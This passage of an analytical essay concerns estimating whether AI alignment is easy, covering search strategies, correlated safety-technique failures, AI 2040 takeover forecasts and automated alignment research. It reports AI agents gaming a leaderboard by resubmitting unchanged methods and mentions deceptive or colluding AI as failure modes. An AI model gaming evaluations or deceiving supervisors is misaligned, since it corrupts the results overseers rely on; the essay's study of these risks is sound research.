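Wu's main result is about the order in which people should work on their approaches to get a solution as soon as possible. When they know how difficult the problem is, they should work on one approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good and think of another. When they don't know the difficulty, they should return to approaches they have dropped.

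The case of known difficulty is simpler because work on one approach gives no information about the others. A new approach is always worth the same, and a dropped one is as unpromising as when the person left it, so if dropping it was right then, it is still right not to return. The fixed amount of effort spent on each approach before dropping it is higher when new approaches are harder to devise, and lower when valid approaches work faster.

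When the difficulty is unknown, each failure also affects the credence in every other approach. In the example with ν = 0.2 and even odds, 3 units of failed effort lower the credence that the first approach is valid from 20% to 9%. If nine other approaches then fail after 3 units each, that credence rises to 13%. Their failures make it more likely that the problem is hard, and 3 units without success are weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard. The same failures make a new approach less attractive, because it would probably work slowly too.

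In the first of the proof's two main steps, Wu shows that anyone who is not devising a new approach should work on whichever existing approach has had the least effort. If they work on a more heavily tried approach instead, swapping a little of that effort with later effort on the less tried one would make success come earlier on average. This is true whether the problem is easy or hard, so the person doesn't need to know which it is.

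The second step shows that the effort each approach must receive before it is worth devising another keeps rising. Suppose it stopped rising at some point. Wu shows that it could then never rise again, so the person would never go back to an old approach and would only have to decide how long to spend on each one before leaving it for good. But every failed approach makes them more confident that the problem is hard, and a hard problem requires more patience, so they should spend longer on each new approach than on the last, which contradicts the assumption that the required effort had stopped rising.

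Together, the two steps explain why the person returns to an earlier approach. The second approach starts with no effort, so the person works on it alone until it has caught up with the first. By then the required amount of effort has risen, and both approaches fall short of it. The person therefore works on both before thinking of a third. In one of Wu's numerical examples, they spend the first 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the next 1.06 on the second. They then return briefly to the first, dividing their effort between the two for 0.13 units before starting a third.

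A return to an old approach doesn't prove that people were uncertain about difficulty. Wu notes that if some approaches look more promising from the start, people would try those first and might return to them even if they knew how difficult the problem was, because the remaining ideas are worse.

*SailSearch* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers reopened a search after its first failures. AI agents were looking for optimisation problems that are hard to solve, and one agent treated a few small failed experiments as a reason to give up on a whole family of ideas. A human objected and asked a second agent for new directions. The second agent proposed six, one of which became the basis of the final result. The case illustrates how little a few failed variants may reveal about the family they belong to, though a single success can't show that reopening a search is usually worthwhile.

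The effort a method receives depends on how the other methods have done. Developers may drop a technique and then return to it after the others fail. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, the weighting should allow for that later work. If everyone knew, it would be reasonable to give the dropped technique no further effort.

### Approaches that fail together

The formula multiplies the approaches' chances of failure, which is correct only if their validity is independent. If all ten approaches are valid or flawed together, they count as one approach, and the chance of solving the easy problem falls from 74% to 20%. If they form two families of five, and the approaches within each family are valid or flawed together, the chance is 36%, the same as for two separate approaches. For the hard problem, the chance falls only from 17.5% to 13%, even if all ten are valid or flawed together.

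Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from failure. Ten failed approaches raise the credence in "hard" to 76% if they are independent, but only to 52% if they all succeed or fail together. Someone who counts ten variants of RLHF as ten separate attempts will therefore overestimate the chance that at least one works, and will be too confident that alignment is hard if none does.

Dung and Mai give an extreme example of the same problem. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

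They then examine how far seven actual proposals share *failure modes*, the conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. The seven failure modes they list include sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that learn to deceive early in training, and systems that collude with each other. Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system, are vulnerable to the same six. RLHF is vulnerable to all of these six except collusion. These three techniques are also the ones that are cheap and easy to add to current training. By contrast, combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a network's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, would leave very few conditions that defeat both.

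A small safety budget pays mainly for techniques that tend to fail in the same worlds, so trying several of them adds little protection. A larger budget can pay for techniques that fail in different worlds. If we chose the weights for methods and effort separately, we would miss this link and probably overestimate what developers can achieve with a small budget.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests on theoretical argument rather than measured failures. Counting shared failure modes also gives only a rough idea of correlation, because some failure modes are more likely to occur than others. Two techniques that share just one failure mode will usually fail together if that one occurs.

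AI systems that do research can produce many approaches cheaply, but these may not be independent either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid human researchers. In Wu's model, cheaper ideas mean that people should try more of them and spend less on each. But 98% of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used the same basic training technique. For power seeking, the figure was 95%. The study's 1,601 methods therefore amount to far fewer than 1,601 independent attempts.

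The agents still improved the scores on all ten problems, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. When a judge forced extra agents to propose more novel methods, the results in open-ended behavioural tests were much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. These findings are compatible with Wu's model, in which extra breadth helps little when the standard approach is valid. The problems in this study had public benchmarks and a large literature, so a valid approach was probably easy to find. Breadth is likely to matter more for problems where the standard approach may be flawed.

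To judge whether two approaches are independent, it is better to ask which technical fact would make both fail, and how likely that fact is, than to measure how different they look. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tracked an AI research agent over 300 rounds of changes to a program. A measure of surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, but the entropy of the agent's ideas, which measures how evenly they are spread over different kinds, fell from 1.76 to 1.18. That is like going from about six equally common kinds of idea to about three.

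### Effort that responds to difficulty

So far the weighting has been the same in every world. But people may work harder if alignment turns out to be hard, or relax if early results are reassuring. Suppose they spend 1 unit of effort when the problem is easy and 10 when it is hard, spread over ten approaches in both cases. The formula depends only on the product of λ and the effort on each approach, which is 0.1 in both cases. The easy and hard problems therefore have the same 17.5% chance of being solved, although the hard one needs ten times as much work.

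In this case, failure was equally likely for both problems, so an observer who learns only that the attempt failed can't update on difficulty. The opposite response exaggerates the difference between the problems. If people spend 10 units of effort on the easy problem but lose hope and spend only 1 on the hard one, the chances of success are 74% and 2%.

To allow for such responses, we can write the weighting as μ_w, with a separate distribution for each world:

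A(w) = ∫ s(m, e, w) dμ_w(m, e)

This score is still well defined, but it no longer measures only how hard the technical problem is. A world could count as easy because alignment takes little work there, or because alignment is hard and people respond with enormous effort.

Whether the weighting should vary with difficulty depends on the question. In a forecast of whether developers will succeed, it should vary, because how they react to the difficulty affects the outcome. To compare how hard alignment is in different worlds, we should hold the weighting fixed, because otherwise a world with ten times the difficulty and ten times the effort looks no harder. A funder deciding how much to spend should also hold it fixed and repeat the calculation for each budget under consideration, since a forecast of total spending may already include the funder's own decision.

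People also can't respond directly to the true world, because they don't know which one it is. They respond to evidence, such as failed experiments, and how they divide their effort depends on what they know about difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt points out in *Areas of endeavour*. It is often clearer to fix a *rule* for allocating effort and apply it in every world. Wu's optimal search is one such rule, which specifies what to do after any sequence of failures without requiring people to know the difficulty.

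A simpler rule would be to work on ten approaches in parallel, stop at the first success, and give up after 10 units. The chances of success are again 74% if the problem is easy and 17.5% if it is hard. But because people stop when they succeed, they spend about 5 units on average if the problem is easy and about 9 if it is hard. Someone who treated these averages as budgets would think the hard problem had received almost twice the resources, even though people were prepared to spend 10 units on either. When effort depends on results, the weighting should describe the rule and its maximum budget, not the amount people end up spending.

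## Where the weights can come from

Even with a list of methods, a scale for effort and the links between the two, someone still needs to choose the weights. They can come from a forecast of what developers will do, from a standard set of methods and budgets that researchers agree on, as they do with a benchmark, or from a record of what a research process actually tries. Each source suits a different question, so people who have the same beliefs about alignment can get very different weights by using different sources. Someone who is about to choose a method may not need weights at all.

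### A forecast of what developers will do

A forecast is the right source of weights for someone who wants to know how things will turn out. It has to cover everything developers might do, and a set of published estimates from 2026 shows how hard that is.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040*. In its Plan A, the United States and China make a verified deal to slow down AI development, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and researchers spend the extra decade mostly on safety. The announcement calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the large amount of safety work in the scenario shouldn't be read as a forecast of effort.

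One forecast gives separate estimates for the probability of a scenario and the chance of catastrophe within it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that the authors give Plan A or something like it a probability of 5–20%. Even in that scenario, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. The scenario therefore contributes between 4 and 17 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.05 × 0.85 and 0.20 × 0.85). Calculating the overall chance also requires an estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe without such a plan, which carries the other 80–95% of the weight. If Plan A has a probability of 5%, the two reported figures alone are compatible with any overall chance from 4% to 99%.

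Catastrophe also covers more than alignment failure. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control over AI first among the problems of superintelligence, but he also listed concentration of power, a third world war and terrorists with bioweapons. An aligned system could play a part in any of the last three.

Eli Lifland, one of the six people behind *AI 2040*, wrote a supplement to the scenario that fills most of the gap. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures in the table. The odds are the range across five of the authors, and the last column contains Lifland's own medians, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029.

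| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's programme and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25–50% | 25% |

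The odds for Plan A are slightly lower here than in the interview summary, perhaps because the summary also counts "something like it". The midpoints of the five ranges add up to 89.5%, leaving 10.5% for everything else, including an indefinite halt to frontier development. Weighting Lifland's chances by these midpoints gives 35 percentage points. The remaining possibilities could add between 0 and 10.5 points, so the total is between 35% and 46%. This is only an illustration, since no author holds the midpoint view and Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but it is much more informative than a range from 4% to 99%.

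The supplement also shows what its authors disagree about. Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt give Plan D, a race, similar probabilities of 30% and 28%. But Kokotajlo thinks the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover in a race is 10%, while Greenblatt thinks it is 55%, so Plan D adds 3 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall figure and 15 to Greenblatt's. Evidence about alignment could help settle that disagreement. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gives Plan D 50%. Evidence about politics and companies is relevant to his disagreement with Kokotajlo about how likely a race is.

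Anyone who takes weights from existing estimates needs to check what each estimate is conditional on as carefully as the number itself. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors put the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which implies a 19–30% chance of a takeover. If every such takeover is a total catastrophe, the chance of total catastrophe should be at least 19%, but Kokotajlo's figure is about 15%. He may have assumed that the deal holds, whereas an attempt at Plan A could also lead to a deal that collapses after a few years. If so, multiplying the 15% by the probability of an attempt would be wrong, because the 15% covers only attempts in which the deal holds.

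Even a complete table of this kind gives the probability of success, not the probability of an easy world, because Lifland's 72% already averages over all the ways the technical facts might be. To say how likely an easy world is, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of success separately for each kind of world.

The world could avoid a takeover without aligning AI systems. A government could prevent one by halting AI development, though only for as long as the halt lasts, and a company might contain a misaligned system by watching it closely. If the success condition is alignment, these outcomes don't count as successes.

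These plans also specify effort more fully than method. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already sorted strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they buy for safety work: about ten years for its Plan A, one to three years for Plan B and two to nine months for Plan C. In Lifland's supplement, a race includes about 200 researcher-years of safety work. Plan A includes about a million, which is 5,000 times as much, or roughly 12 doublings, and its chance of avoiding a takeover is 47 percentage points higher. The plans differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the return on effort, but the supplement seems to treat additional effort as very important.

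Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if the world carried out Plan A really well, but his all-things-considered view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". These opinions are consistent because the first assumes a particular amount of effort and the second is weighted by what he expects people to do. He also doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few years.

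The main drawback of using a forecast as the weighting is that it changes with the news. Plan A was less than a month old when Kokotajlo spoke to Lawfare, and he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. He was also encouraged by a petition in which about a thousand employees of AI companies supported giving governments the power to slow development. News like this can change the easy-world probability even though nobody has learnt anything about alignment.

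### An agreed reference portfolio

The alternative is to fix the weighting by agreement. Statisticians do this when they measure inflation with a standard basket of goods, even though nobody buys the goods in exactly those proportions. A *reference portfolio* for alignment would be a published list of methods and effort levels, with a weight for each. For example, it might give a third of the weight each to behavioural training, scalable oversight and interpretability-based oversight, with effort log-uniform between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years. If two people used the same portfolio, success condition and threshold but gave different probabilities, they would have to disagree about the technical facts.

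Machine learning has a useful precedent. Before training a model, researchers choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the size of each training step. They usually try many combinations and report the best result, so a technique can look better simply because someone spent longer tuning it. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best result to expect from each number of attempts.

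The mathematics is simple. Suppose a researcher draws settings at random from a stated search distribution, and F(t) is the probability that one draw scores at most t. If the draws are independent, all n of them score at most t with probability F(t)ⁿ. Therefore

P(best of n draws exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 95% of settings fall short of some target, one random draw has a 5% chance of reaching it, ten independent draws have a 40% chance, and fifty have a 92% chance. In the success function, the number of draws, n, is the effort, and the search distribution the settings are drawn from is part of the definition of the method.

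Which of two techniques is better can depend on the number of attempts, n. For example, if one technique always scores 70 and another scores 60 with nine settings out of ten and 90 with the tenth, the second technique's expected best score is 90 − 30 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 63 for one attempt, 68 for three and just over 70 for four, so the second technique is better from four attempts onwards. Dodge and colleagues found a similar switch when they compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had the better expected result for up to about ten attempts, and the neural network did better beyond that.

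Stating the budget does not help if the search distribution is a poor choice. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) by comparing two standard ways to train neural networks, plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent did better on an image-recognition task when they searched a narrow range for one of Adam's constants, but Adam did about as well when they widened the range. Both searches looked reasonable, so a researcher could have published either conclusion in good faith. Cooper and colleagues recommend drawing a conclusion only if no other search within a stated budget would support the opposite one.

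Later work has improved the statistics and made the rules stricter. Raphael Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the estimator in *Show Your Work* is biased towards values that are too low, and in 2024 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues published a way to put confidence bands around the whole curve. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training procedures that George Dahl and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closest to a reference portfolio. It fixes the hardware and the target score for each task. In one of its two divisions, entrants must also declare in advance a single search space for all the tasks, and the organisers draw a fixed number of settings from it.

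A reference portfolio for alignment would need the same discipline, because whoever chooses the shares strongly influences the answer. A company would prefer a portfolio that includes its own techniques. Agreeing on the shares is much easier before anyone has calculated the probability they imply.

Agreement also doesn't make the shares correct. In the earlier example with an open and a legible world, the three people would all have reported 0% if they had agreed to weight the two methods equally. Their figures would then be comparable, but 0% would be no better than the original 80% or 20% as a prediction of what developers will achieve.

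A portfolio also goes out of date as researchers invent new methods and abandon old ones. When statisticians change the basket of goods used to measure inflation, they calculate inflation with both the old and new baskets for an overlapping period, and the same approach would work here. If the easy-world probability rises from 30% to 45% in a year, and switching portfolios accounts for 10 of those 15 points, the other 5 come from changed beliefs about alignment.

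### Measured research runs

Weights can also come from recording what researchers try and how well it works. This is difficult with human researchers, who work slowly and rarely publish their failures. AI agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days and log every one. Chen and colleagues ran a good test of this approach, in which the agents tended to converge on one technique for each problem.

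Each run focused on one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end graphics processor. The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents ran on a much more capable model.

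The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, a method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard for a method to do well if it neglects one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks but 1% on a third scores 16%, while the ordinary average would be 43%. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

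For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a broad success condition seems to have been essential.

The methods that the agents proposed in these runs can serve as a measured weighting, and the methods' scores are evidence about the success function. The two should be kept separate because the proposals reflect the agents' habits. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' convergence on one technique to the dominant literature on each problem, so a weighting taken from the runs would partly measure which papers were popular. That weighting would still be a useful forecast if developers handed this kind of work to similar agents.

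The same scores can also support very different claims, depending on whether we consider one method or a whole search. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each problem. Suppose 2% of methods reach some high standard. A single method drawn at random has a 2% chance of reaching it, but 150 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The agents' attempts weren't independent, since they read one another's results and improved on them, but a long search is still more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

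A long search also makes its best method look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points above the true value. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would give it a higher score. Counting these resubmissions as separate methods would also distort the weighting.

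Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of these, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

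This does not show that the agents have better ideas. The humans could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison. There were only about four human ideas per problem. If every human or agent idea had an independent 2% chance of reaching the standard, at least one of four would reach it about 8% of the time, and at least one of 150 about 95% of the time. The experiment therefore varies the number of attempts as well as the kind of researcher.

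A fairer test compared 30 further runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. For this kind of problem, the initial weights may not matter much if the search is long enough and gets reliable feedback.

Reliable feedback may be missing for more capable systems. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They add that dangerous behaviour might first appear in a new model before anyone has built a benchmark for it, or only after days of autonomous work. If the behaviour took days to appear, every experiment would take much longer, and an agent could not try hundreds of methods at half an hour each.

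The best evidence that the results might transfer comes from a test on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable Anthropic model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for the checkpoint. The best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging because developers will need weaker models to help align stronger ones. But the test covered the same ten known problems, and the difference in capability was small.

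The undetected errors that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about would also appear in the record as successes. Suppose 2% of methods pass the tests, but a third of those only appear to work. A search through 150 methods would return one that passes about 95% of the time, but one that really works only about 63% of the time. A longer search would push the apparent success rate towards 100%, while the true rate could not exceed 67%. The true rate could be lower if the methods that fool the tests also tend to get the highest scores.

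Anyone who uses measured runs to estimate a future system's chance of success should therefore give a separate credence that the results carry over. Suppose the measured chance of success is 95%. Someone has 40% credence that this figure applies to a far more capable system, and thinks the chance is 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50%. Further runs on today's problems could make the 95% more precise, but most of the uncertainty is in the 40% and the 20%.

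### Weights on one's own options

So far the weights have been based on other people's choices or a common standard. Now suppose the head of an alignment team is about to choose between behavioural training and interpretability-based oversight. She could try to predict her own decision and use that prediction as the weighting, but it is unclear whether this makes sense.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the person is choosing between. Isaac Levi held a similar view, which he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction." On this view, while the team leader is still deciding what to do, she can have a credence about what a competitor will do, but not about what she will do herself.

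One argument for this view is about betting. Philosophers often measure a credence by the odds at which someone would accept a bet. But if the team leader were offered a large enough prize for predicting that she will choose interpretability, she could take the bet and then make that choice. The odds she accepts would reflect the size of the prize, not how likely she had thought the choice was.

Levi also argued that such credences would leave nothing to decide. Suppose the team leader is certain that she will choose rationally, and she knows that behavioural training is a better option than interpretability. She must then give probability zero to choosing interpretability. But if she is certain she won't choose it, it is hard to see how it can still be one of her options.

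Alan Hájek rejects this view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He thinks the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of credence. A bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure, but that doesn't mean the credence didn't exist. Other people can use the team leader's past decisions to estimate what she will choose, and she has the same evidence and usually more. Levi's argument is also weaker for real people, who are rarely certain that they will choose rationally and often don't know which option is best until they have finished thinking.

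Denying these credences creates another problem. The team leader's overall probability of success is the average of her chances of success with each method, weighted by the probability that she chooses that method. If she has no probability for her choice, she generally has no overall probability of success either, although a colleague can have one. Hájek's position therefore seems more plausible, at least for someone who has not yet made up her mind.

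Who is right hardly matters for the decision, though. With the credences from the example of the open and the legible world, behavioural training has an overall chance of success of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and interpretability has 34%. If the methods cost the same and she cares only about success, she should choose behavioural training. The success probabilities from that example's three weightings are irrelevant to her, because she won't pick a method by lottery.

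A decider ranks her options by the chance of success *given* each one. That chance does not depend on how likely she is to choose the option, so she does not need to weight the options by how likely she is to choose them, even if she is entitled to a credence about her own choice.

The same applies to *AI 2040*. For a president deciding which plan to attempt in 2029, the useful column in Lifland's table is the one with the chances of avoiding a takeover. It would be absurd for the president to reject Plan A because forecasters thought a president was unlikely to choose it. An outside observer who wants to predict the outcome needs both columns. Plan A needs a deal with China, so the president's estimate of the chance that an attempt at it succeeds still has to account for the chance that China refuses or later withdraws.

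Most decision-makers control only part of what happens. A funder, for example, sets the budget, but the researchers who receive the money choose the methods. The funder needs to forecast which methods the researchers would use at each budget under consideration, but needs no probability for the budget itself. Suppose that on the original budget they would put three quarters of their effort into behavioural training and one quarter into interpretability. If these shares are the chances that each method is the one used, the success probability is 65.5%. With ten times the money, each 0.2 in the example rises to 0.7, so the overall chance of success is 86% for behavioural training and 74% for interpretability. If the researchers would then be equally likely to use either method, the success probability is 80%. The funder can decide whether the increase from 65.5% to 80% is worth the extra money.

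A team leader planning for later years is in the same position. She can choose a method today, but a successor might drop it, or the board might cut the budget before the work is finished. She can only predict those choices, so they still need weights.

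## Calculating, testing and reporting the probability

Once someone has chosen the weights, only arithmetic remains. A small invented example with three worlds shows every step.

Someone assigns credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to three possible worlds, E, M and H. In E, ordinary training tends to produce honest systems. In M, systems learn to hide bad aims from people who judge only their behaviour, but good interpretability tools usually expose those aims. In H, even those tools rarely help. A system meets the success condition if it does a human alignment researcher's work for a year without deliberately deceiving its supervisors. Developers can spend either 1,000 researcher-years (low effort) or 10,000 (high effort) on one of three methods.

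| Method and effort | Success in E | Success in M | Success in H | Training-heavy weight | Oversight-heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural training, low | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Behavioural training, high | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight with interpretability, low | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight with interpretability, high | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
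| New theory, low | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| New theory, high | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two columns show two possible weightings. A forecaster might choose the training-heavy one if she expects companies to race each other and rely on cheap, familiar techniques, and the oversight-heavy one if she expects governments to slow the race and fund interpretability research.

With the training-heavy weighting, the easiness score of M is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is below the threshold τ = 0.5, so M is not an easy world. The same calculation gives the following results for the other worlds.

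| Weighting | A(E) | A(M) | A(H) | Easy-world probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-heavy | 0.895 | 0.32 | 0.029 | 30% | 41% |
| Oversight-heavy | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.117 | 70% | 54% |

The person's beliefs about the technical facts are the same in both rows. The easy-world probabilities differ by 40 points because M, which has a credence of 0.4, passes the threshold under one weighting and fails under the other. The success probabilities differ by only 13 points.

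The best-method definition doesn't use a weighting. With a budget of 10,000 researcher-years, the highest chances of success in the three worlds are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2, so E and M pass and the probability is 70%. With only 1,000 researcher-years, the highest chances are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, so only E passes and the probability drops to 30%. Anyone who uses this definition therefore still has to state the budget.

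### Testing the result

One useful test is to move gradually from one weighting to the other. If a fraction t of the mixture comes from the oversight-heavy weighting, M's score is 0.32 + 0.28t. When t reaches about 64%, the score reaches 0.5 and the easy-world probability jumps from 30% to 70%, while the success probability stays at about 49%.

The jump is so large partly because the example has only three worlds. Suppose we divide M into four equally likely worlds whose scores differ from M's original score by −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The easy-world probability then rises by 10 points when t reaches each of about 11%, 46% and 82%, and it ends at 60% instead of 70%. The success probability stays the same because the four differences cancel out. An easy-world probability based on a few broad worlds is therefore less reliable than it looks, especially if a high-probability world scores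 close to the threshold.

A forecaster who considers the two weightings equally likely can combine them in two ways. If she averages the two easy-world probabilities, she gets 50%, which is her credence that the world is easy under whichever weighting turns out to describe developers correctly. If she averages the weightings first, M's score is 0.46 and she gets 30%, which is her credence that the world is easy under her overall forecast. Both figures are legitimate, but she has to say which one she means. Her success probability is 47% either way.

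The threshold needs a test of its own.

| Threshold τ | Training-heavy | Oversight-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tried only the thresholds 0.3 and 0.8 would conclude that the weighting makes no difference. Averaging the easy-world probability over all thresholds from 0 to 1, counted equally, gives the success probability. With the training-heavy weighting, E passes 89.5% of the thresholds, M passes 32% and H passes 2.9%. Weighting these shares by the credences gives the 41% in the table above. The success probability doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so it is the safer number to report if there is room for only one.

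Splitting a method changes nothing here either, as long as we divide its weight too. But if someone lists low-effort behavioural training as five identical variants in the oversight-heavy weighting and gives each the full weight of 0.1, the weights add up to 1.4. After we rescale them to total 1, M scores only 0.49 and the easy-world probability falls from 70% to 30%.

It also helps to find out which estimate matters most. With the oversight-heavy weighting, M counts as easy mainly because high-effort oversight has a 0.8 chance of success in M. If that chance were below about 0.63, M would not meet the threshold. A person who reports 70% should be ready to defend the 0.8 estimate above all.

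### Reporting a range

If we can't justify choosing one weighting, we can calculate the probability under every weighting we consider reasonable. A similar approach to credences, which has a large literature, replaces a single probability function with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The lowest probability that any member gives a proposition is the proposition's *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*.

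For example, suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3. The probabilities of blue and yellow could each be anything from 0 to 2/3, but they always add up to 2/3, and we lose that fact if we report only the ranges.

A range of easy-world probabilities can lose information in the same way. If we accept both weightings and every mixture of them, the lower probability is 30% and the upper is 70%. Every mixture gives either 30% or 70%, so reporting "30–70%" misleadingly suggests that 50% is a reasonable middle estimate.

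This range also has a different cause from those in most of the literature. The person in our example has precise credences in all three worlds, but she hasn't settled whether "easy" means "E is actual" or "E or M is actual". If her credences are imprecise as well, she should report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Suppose her credence in M could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, with the rest split equally between E and H. Her easy-world probability is then 25–35% with the training-heavy weighting and 65–75% with the oversight-heavy one. Technical evidence could narrow each range, but it can't determine which one she should use.

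Using a set of probability distributions helps when nobody knows the scale of a problem. As Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the set can contain one distribution that is uniform over a quantity and another that is uniform over its reciprocal, so we don't have to choose between scales such as total effort and the rate of progress. We can then say that a person is more confident in one proposition than another only if every distribution in the set gives the first a higher probability.

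This has a drawback, though. The three distributions in the earlier effort example put the chance that a budget would be enough at 0.9%, 33% and 90%, so a set that contains all three gives very little guidance on whether to fund the work. And if a range runs from 0 to 100%, evidence usually can't narrow it. Suppose an experiment is four times as likely to give a certain result in easy worlds as in others. That result moves a range of 30–70% to about 63–90% but leaves a range of 0–100% unchanged. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. A person who wants to learn from experiments should leave out the most extreme probabilities, even if she can't say exactly where to set the cutoff.

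### Elga's objection: two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects imprecise credences altogether. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable rule for how a person with imprecise credences should act. His example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga rejects imprecise credences even here, although it is natural to think that nobody should have a precise credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

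To apply his argument to alignment, suppose that we have fixed the definition of "easy" and that a person's credence in it ranges from 30% to 70%. She cares only about money, and she knows that she will receive two offers, one right after the other:

- *Bet A.* She loses $10 if alignment is easy and wins $15 if it isn't.
- *Bet B.* She wins $15 if alignment is easy and loses $10 if it isn't.

If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both would be irrational. But each bet alone has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, depending on which credence in her range we use. It seems she may refuse Bet A and, a moment later, refuse Bet B for the same reason.

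Elga considers several ways for her to avoid this problem. She could act on the midpoint of her range, 50%, but then she might as well have had a precise credence from the start. She could narrow her range after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about alignment. Or she could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. But once Bet A is gone, Bet B offers her the same payoffs as if Bet A had never existed. If she could reasonably refuse Bet B when it is the only bet offered, Elga sees no reason why a person who cares only about money should keep to the plan.

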